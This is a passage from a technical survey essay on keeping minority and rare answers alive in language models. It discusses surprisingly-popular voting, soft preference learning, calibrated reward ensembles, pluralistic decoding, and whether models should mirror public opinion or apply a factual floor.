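Extending their two-answer equation shows when this could rescue a rare answer. Suppose one model gives the correct year 40% of the time, its partner gives it 70% of the time, and both draw large groups of samples. The partner's vote pushes the first model towards the correct year, while the first model's vote pushes the partner away from it. Both move at about the same speed, but the first model is closer to 50%, so it crosses first, and from then on both votes favour the correct year.

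If the first model starts at 30% and its partner at 60%, the partner drops below 50% first, and both end up with the wrong year. Under these assumptions, the model with the larger lead determines the final answer of both, whether or not that answer is right.

For obscure facts, the most useful partner would be a model trained on different sources. Li found that consecutive GPT-5 releases seldom shared a wrong answer about a rare fact, which is fairly encouraging. But even if two models make different mistakes, their exchange might only produce agreement on a guess when neither has stored the fact.

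### Choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer

*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to identify a correct answer that only a minority of people give. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In the paper's experiments, which included questions on general knowledge and medical diagnosis, it made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

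Suppose 100 people choose between 1931 and 1913 for the bridge. Sixty confuse it with the famous bridge and choose 1931, and they expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 40 know the answer is 1913 but realise that the confusion is common, so they expect 80% of people to choose 1931. The average prediction for 1931 is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86%, which leaves 14% for 1913. The method picks 1913 because its actual share of the votes, 40%, is higher than predicted.

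This works because people who know the answer also have some idea of the mistake others will make. Samples from one language model don't divide into informed and uninformed groups in the same way. If the model predicted its own votes perfectly, no answer would be surprising, and all of them would tie. If it predicted them badly, an answer might seem surprising only because the prediction was poor.

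Asking the model what *most people* would say may work better. Suppose it predicts that 85% of people would say 1931, 10% would say 1913 and 2.5% would give each of the two stray years, while its own samples give 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. 1913 is the most surprisingly popular answer if the measure is the difference in percentage points, because its share is 20 points above the prediction. The stray years rank first if the measure is the ratio, with four times their predicted share against three times for 1913. A developer would have to choose the measure carefully, because random errors can look like hidden knowledge.

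Researchers could test this without training a model. They would collect votes and predictions from several unrelated models on obscure questions with known answers, then count how often the surprisingly popular answer was right when the most common one was wrong, and how often the reverse happened. Questions about invented bridges would again serve as a control.

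## Ways to keep minority views in the model

No tool can look up the correct position on a new tax the way a search engine might look up the date a bridge opened. Methods for keeping minority views therefore try to preserve several answers rather than find the right one, and they need a record or estimate of what different people think.

### Agreement within a named group

Agreement among a model's answers doesn't have to favour the majority. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, use it to infer the opinions of particular groups, such as Nigerians or American Republicans. Their method uses agreement among a group's answers to different questions, whereas a majority vote uses agreement among repeated answers to the same question. They assume that a group's views on some issues help predict its views on others.

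The method starts with claims about how most people in a group would answer various survey questions, and labels each claim true or false at random. It then changes labels and keeps the changes that make each label easier for a base model to predict from the rest. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make the labels harder to predict, so that the search doesn't get stuck. The labeled claims then go into a prompt as examples for an instruction-tuned model, which predicts the group's answers to new questions.

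Suppose the search has to label a group's views on a fuel tax and a carbon tax. The base model gives a 90% chance that the group opposes one tax if it opposes the other, and a 70% chance that it supports one if it supports the other. Multiplying the two predictions for each pair of labels gives 0.81 for opposing both, 0.49 for supporting both and 0.03 for supporting one and opposing the other. The search would therefore label the group as opposing both taxes, even if the group actually supports one of them.

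On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions, Llama-3.1-70B picked a country's most common answer 71.7% of the time with these labels and 71.2% with labels from the real survey. On OpinionQA, which covers American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Without any examples, the model scored 63.9% on GlobalOpinionQA and 69.5% on OpinionQA.

To test whether coherence was responsible, Mahbub and colleagues randomly altered the labels until they predicted one another less well but were just as accurate overall. The model did worse with these labels on both benchmarks. They report a gap of about eight points on each, but their detailed results for GlobalOpinionQA show 71.7% against 67.0%, a gap of 4.7 points. One of the four parts of the data showed no gap. Coherence seems to help, but perhaps by less than they report in their summary.

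The method has limits as a defence of minority views. It uses the labels only as examples in a prompt, so nobody has yet shown that training on them would keep a group's views in a model's weights. It also targets each group's most common answer. If 55% of Nigerians hold a view, the method treats it as Nigeria's view and ignores the other 45%. On GlobalOpinionQA, only the largest of six models did as well with the inferred labels as with real ones, and a 7-billion-parameter model got worse on three of the study's four benchmarks.

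The labels brought no significant improvement for Nigeria, Russia or American political independents, and results for Brazil got worse. Mahbub and colleagues attribute the weak results for some countries to a lack of relevant training text. The reason is probably different for independents, who disagree among themselves and so are poorly suited to a search for coherent views.

The proposed remedy is to ask people about the questions on which the model is least certain. For each of the three countries with the lowest scores, the researchers added four true survey answers to such questions, one for each part of the data, and ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 points to 70%, while four answers to randomly chosen questions raised it to only 42%. Britain was also among the three countries, so scarce training text can't fully explain the low scores. All these runs used the same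 random seed, so luck in the search may account for some of the large gain from so few answers.

### Separating the two parts of the penalty

Other methods change the training itself. Ordinary preference tuning can turn a 60 to 40 split among raters into 98 to 2, and Slocum and colleagues trace this to the KL penalty. The penalty is cross-entropy minus entropy, all multiplied by β. Cross-entropy is high when the model writes text that is improbable under the starting model, and entropy is high when the model's answers are varied. Because β scales both terms, developers can't use it to encourage variety without also tying the model more closely to its starting point.

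*Soft preference learning* gives each part its own coefficient. The model is trained to maximise

average reward + α · entropy − β · cross-entropy

and the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · *p*^(1/α)

where π_ref is the starting model and *p* is the share of raters who prefer response y. Ordinary tuning is the case where α equals β. The table applies the formula to a 60 to 40 split, with β at 0.1.

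| α | Majority answer's share, if the model starts at 50% | If the model starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary tuning) | 98.3% | 86.5% |
| 0.12 | 96.7% | 82.5% |
| 0.2 | 88.4% | 71.7% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 59.2% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 54.6% |

When α is 1, a model with no initial leaning reproduces the raters' proportions exactly, and one with a strong leaning comes fairly close. But quality declined as α rose, so Slocum and colleagues got the best results from settings between ordinary tuning and full proportionality. They suggest the decline may be partly due to raters' random errors, which ordinary tuning filters out.

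The method did help models find rare correct answers. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, at least one of 128 samples was correct 58.3% of the time, compared with 48.8% after ordinary DPO. Setting α only 10% above β was enough to produce this gain, but with that setting a 60 to 40 split of opinion would still become about 98 to 2.

To test opinions, Slocum and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 60 political statements and had another model rate how strongly each response agreed with the statement. With α set to twice β, the ratings varied more than after ordinary DPO. Raising the sampling temperature of the DPO model to 1.4 produced a similar spread, but the text often broke down into fragments. The test didn't compare the responses with any population's views, so it can't show whether the model represented minority views in proportion to how many people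 hold them.

The method also needs a reward that reflects how many people hold each view, which a majority vote doesn't provide. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, one round of voting would move an answer at 51% up to 73% and an answer at 99% down to 81%. This prevents collapse, but it makes a nearly even split look much like a near consensus.

### Matching the raters' preferences

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, remove the starting model's influence altogether. They show that even with a perfect reward model and a β of 1, the KL penalty distorts proportions, because training multiplies the starting model's odds by the raters' odds. If a model gives an answer 10% of the time and 60% of raters prefer it, the trained model gives it only 14% of the time.

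To find a penalty without this flaw, they solve a differential equation derived from the condition that the model's proportions match the reward model's. The only solution, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, is to add −log π(y) to the reward for each response, where π(y) is the model's probability of giving it. The average of this bonus over the model's responses is the entropy, so the method amounts to soft preference learning with α = 1 and β = 0. The objective then equals a constant minus the KL divergence between the model's proportions and the target proportions, so it is maximised only when the two match exactly.

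The plain version produced unnatural text. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model that has never seen them may score some too highly. Perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, was above 2,300 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, compared with about 7 after ordinary tuning.

Xiao and colleagues therefore match preferences only among responses to which the starting model gives a high enough probability, and apply a KL-style penalty to the rest. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and by 41% for the smaller model (from 1.16 to 0.68). With β at 0.1 instead of 1, the reduction for Llama-2-7B was only 13%.

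The repair partly undermines the original aim, because the starting model again influences which views count. If that model gives a minority's way of arguing a low probability, the matching rule doesn't protect it. Llama's output also had lower entropy than after ordinary tuning (0.79 against 1.05), which is odd for a method that rewards entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold made the model concentrate on more likely responses.

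### Several reward models in place of one

A single reward model has to rank one response above the other, even when people are divided. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues train several reward models and give each a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer an argument for a tax to an argument against it, models with a combined weight of 0.6 should score the argument for the tax higher.

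A developer then trains a separate copy of the language model with each reward model. The developer can choose a copy at random according to the weights, let the user pick one, or show answers from all of them.

The method works without information about who the raters are or which groups they belong to. It trains the first reward model on the share of raters who preferred each response, then trains each new one on the errors that remain. When raters split 60 to 40, a single all-or-nothing reward model does best by siding with the majority, which gives a squared error of 0.4², or 0.16. Two models that favor opposite responses, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, can reduce the error to zero.

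Across four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single model on new prompts, and the gains levelled off at about six. Halpern and colleagues also prove that the number of models needed depends on the error a developer will accept, not on the number of raters. But the method must be calibrated against several people's opinions on each pair of responses, and many developers keep only the majority's choice. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) recommends reporting the full distribution of judgments, with minority reports where appropriate.

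A calibrated set could include a reward model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove outliers without losing too much calibration, but when people are divided, a model has to disagree with raters very often to count as an outlier. In one of their datasets, an average of 63% of raters chose the majority's option, so even the most representative reward model would disagree with a randomly chosen rater about 37% of the time. An outlier has to disagree more than twice as often, or over 74% of the time. A reward model with ordinary preferences on most topics and a hateful view on one would disagree far less often than that, so it would not be removed.

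### Combining perspectives as the model answers

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, leave the model's weights alone and change how it chooses each token. Their *pluralistic decoding* runs the model once without guidance and once with a written comment from each perspective. For each perspective, it then calculates

(1 + α) · log(probability with the comment) − α · log(probability without it)

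and adds up the results, giving more weight to perspectives from which the model is less certain. Here α controls how much the method exaggerates the effect of a comment. Suppose the model opposes a tax 20% of the time without guidance and 40% of the time with a comment from an opponent. With α at 1 and only this perspective, the formula raises opposition to 64%.

On GlobalOpinionQA, the method reduced the distance between the model's answers and the survey results from 0.345 to 0.245 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.414 to 0.239 for Gemma-2-9B, where zero is a perfect match. Luo and colleagues don't report what happens if the model gets the same comments and simply averages the results, so the comments themselves may have produced much of the gain.

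Another method in the same paper needs no comments when the model answers. It uses 50 examples to measure how a comment changes the model's internal activations, then adds that change to the activations on later questions. This reduced the distance to about 0.29 for both models. Adding pluralistic decoding made no difference for Llama and made Gemma's results worse.

Language models simulating different communities wrote the comments on GlobalOpinionQA. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) criticises the earlier work behind this approach for assuming that each simulation represents its community well, which is hard to check. Its method trains on real survey results instead. But surveys don't exist for every question or population, so *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses only data on a population's make-up. Its method prompts a model to answer from many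 perspectives and combines the answers into an estimate. If the model's answers misrepresent a group, the estimate will too, even if the method counts the group's members accurately.

### Whether a model should mirror the public

These methods mostly assume that a model's answers should match the proportions of opinion in some population. Xiao and colleagues defend this with the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that gives only the favourite could lead it to a bad decision.

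This is a good argument for estimating proportions correctly, but it doesn't show that a model should express opinions in those proportions. Halpern and colleagues say that on highly contested issues they don't want a model to mirror the population, and that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises three objections to mirroring. Developers have to decide whose opinions to count, such as those of all users, a local community or experts. Inequality influences which opinions are common, so matching the proportions can reproduce the exclusion of some groups. Opinions also change, so a match can go out of date. The first objection applies to several of the methods that the survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies as distributional. They match the opinions of whole countries, and a national poll may include very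 few members of a small minority.

Others would rather have a model present the disagreement. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism requires value conflicts to be visible when people deliberate, and that no distribution of outputs guarantees this. Each user might still hear only one side.

Because a model can't list every view, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes including a position when enough people hold it, rather than when it seems plausible in the abstract. The rule comes from the theory of justified representation, which political scientists and economists use to study committees. In the standard version, if each person holds one position and an answer has room for four, the answer must include any position held by at least a quarter of people. A view held by 10% is guaranteed a place only if there is room for at least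 ten. Once included, a minority position gets the same consideration as the majority's.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares minority views to minority rights, which constitutions protect because majorities may not. It argues that models are unlikely to express minority views on controversial issues unless society decides to protect them. Asking the public to write a model's principles doesn't necessarily provide that protection. When Anthropic tried this, the resulting constitution left out minority views and included the statements that a majority of voters supported.

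### Views that are mistaken or harmful

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that popularity should not decide which values a model adopts. They propose a fixed minimum standard, which is that a model should be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. They would exclude any view that falls below this standard, however many people hold it. Beyond the minimum, they want models to adapt to local customs and present the range of reasonable views on questions such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

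Their main evidence is that many harmful views aren't rare. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A model that mirrored opinion would endorse this in about 30% of its answers, and more often in countries where most people agree. Most people in many countries reject gay people, so a model that followed local majorities would also reject this minority there.

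One objection is that the floor reflects Kazeev and Phan's own culture. They accept that any defence of it comes from within a tradition, but reply that each part can be checked against something other than opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably. This reply works better for false claims than for harmful values. By their count, physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and someone can favour it without lying. To exclude that view, they would have to rely on evidence that the punishment harms children and on a value judgment, which many people would share, that this harm outweighs what parents want.

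Suppose 60% of a town supports compulsory vaccination for schoolchildren, 35% opposes it because they think parents should decide, and 5% opposes it because they believe vaccines cause autism. A model that mirrored the town would repeat the false claim in about one answer in 20. Xiao and colleagues limit matching to questions with no single correct answer, but that wouldn't keep out the false claim, because whether to require vaccination is one of those questions.

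A rule based on how many people hold a view would probably exclude the autism claim, but only because few people believe it. If a third of the town believed it, the rule would include it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* replies that its standard of equal approval from the different sides should push models towards factual answers. Kazeev and Phan's floor would exclude the claim however many people believed it, and would keep the argument about parents' rights even if only 5% of people made it.

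The floor also protects a rare belief that is true, provided someone can tell that it is. On a question that experts haven't settled, developers would have to judge which minority views are mistaken, and they could suppress a correct one. A model can avoid some of these errors by reporting that a view exists, who holds it and what the evidence is, without endorsing it. It can only do this if it can still describe the view accurately, so even developers who never want a model to argue for a view have a reason not to train that view out of it.
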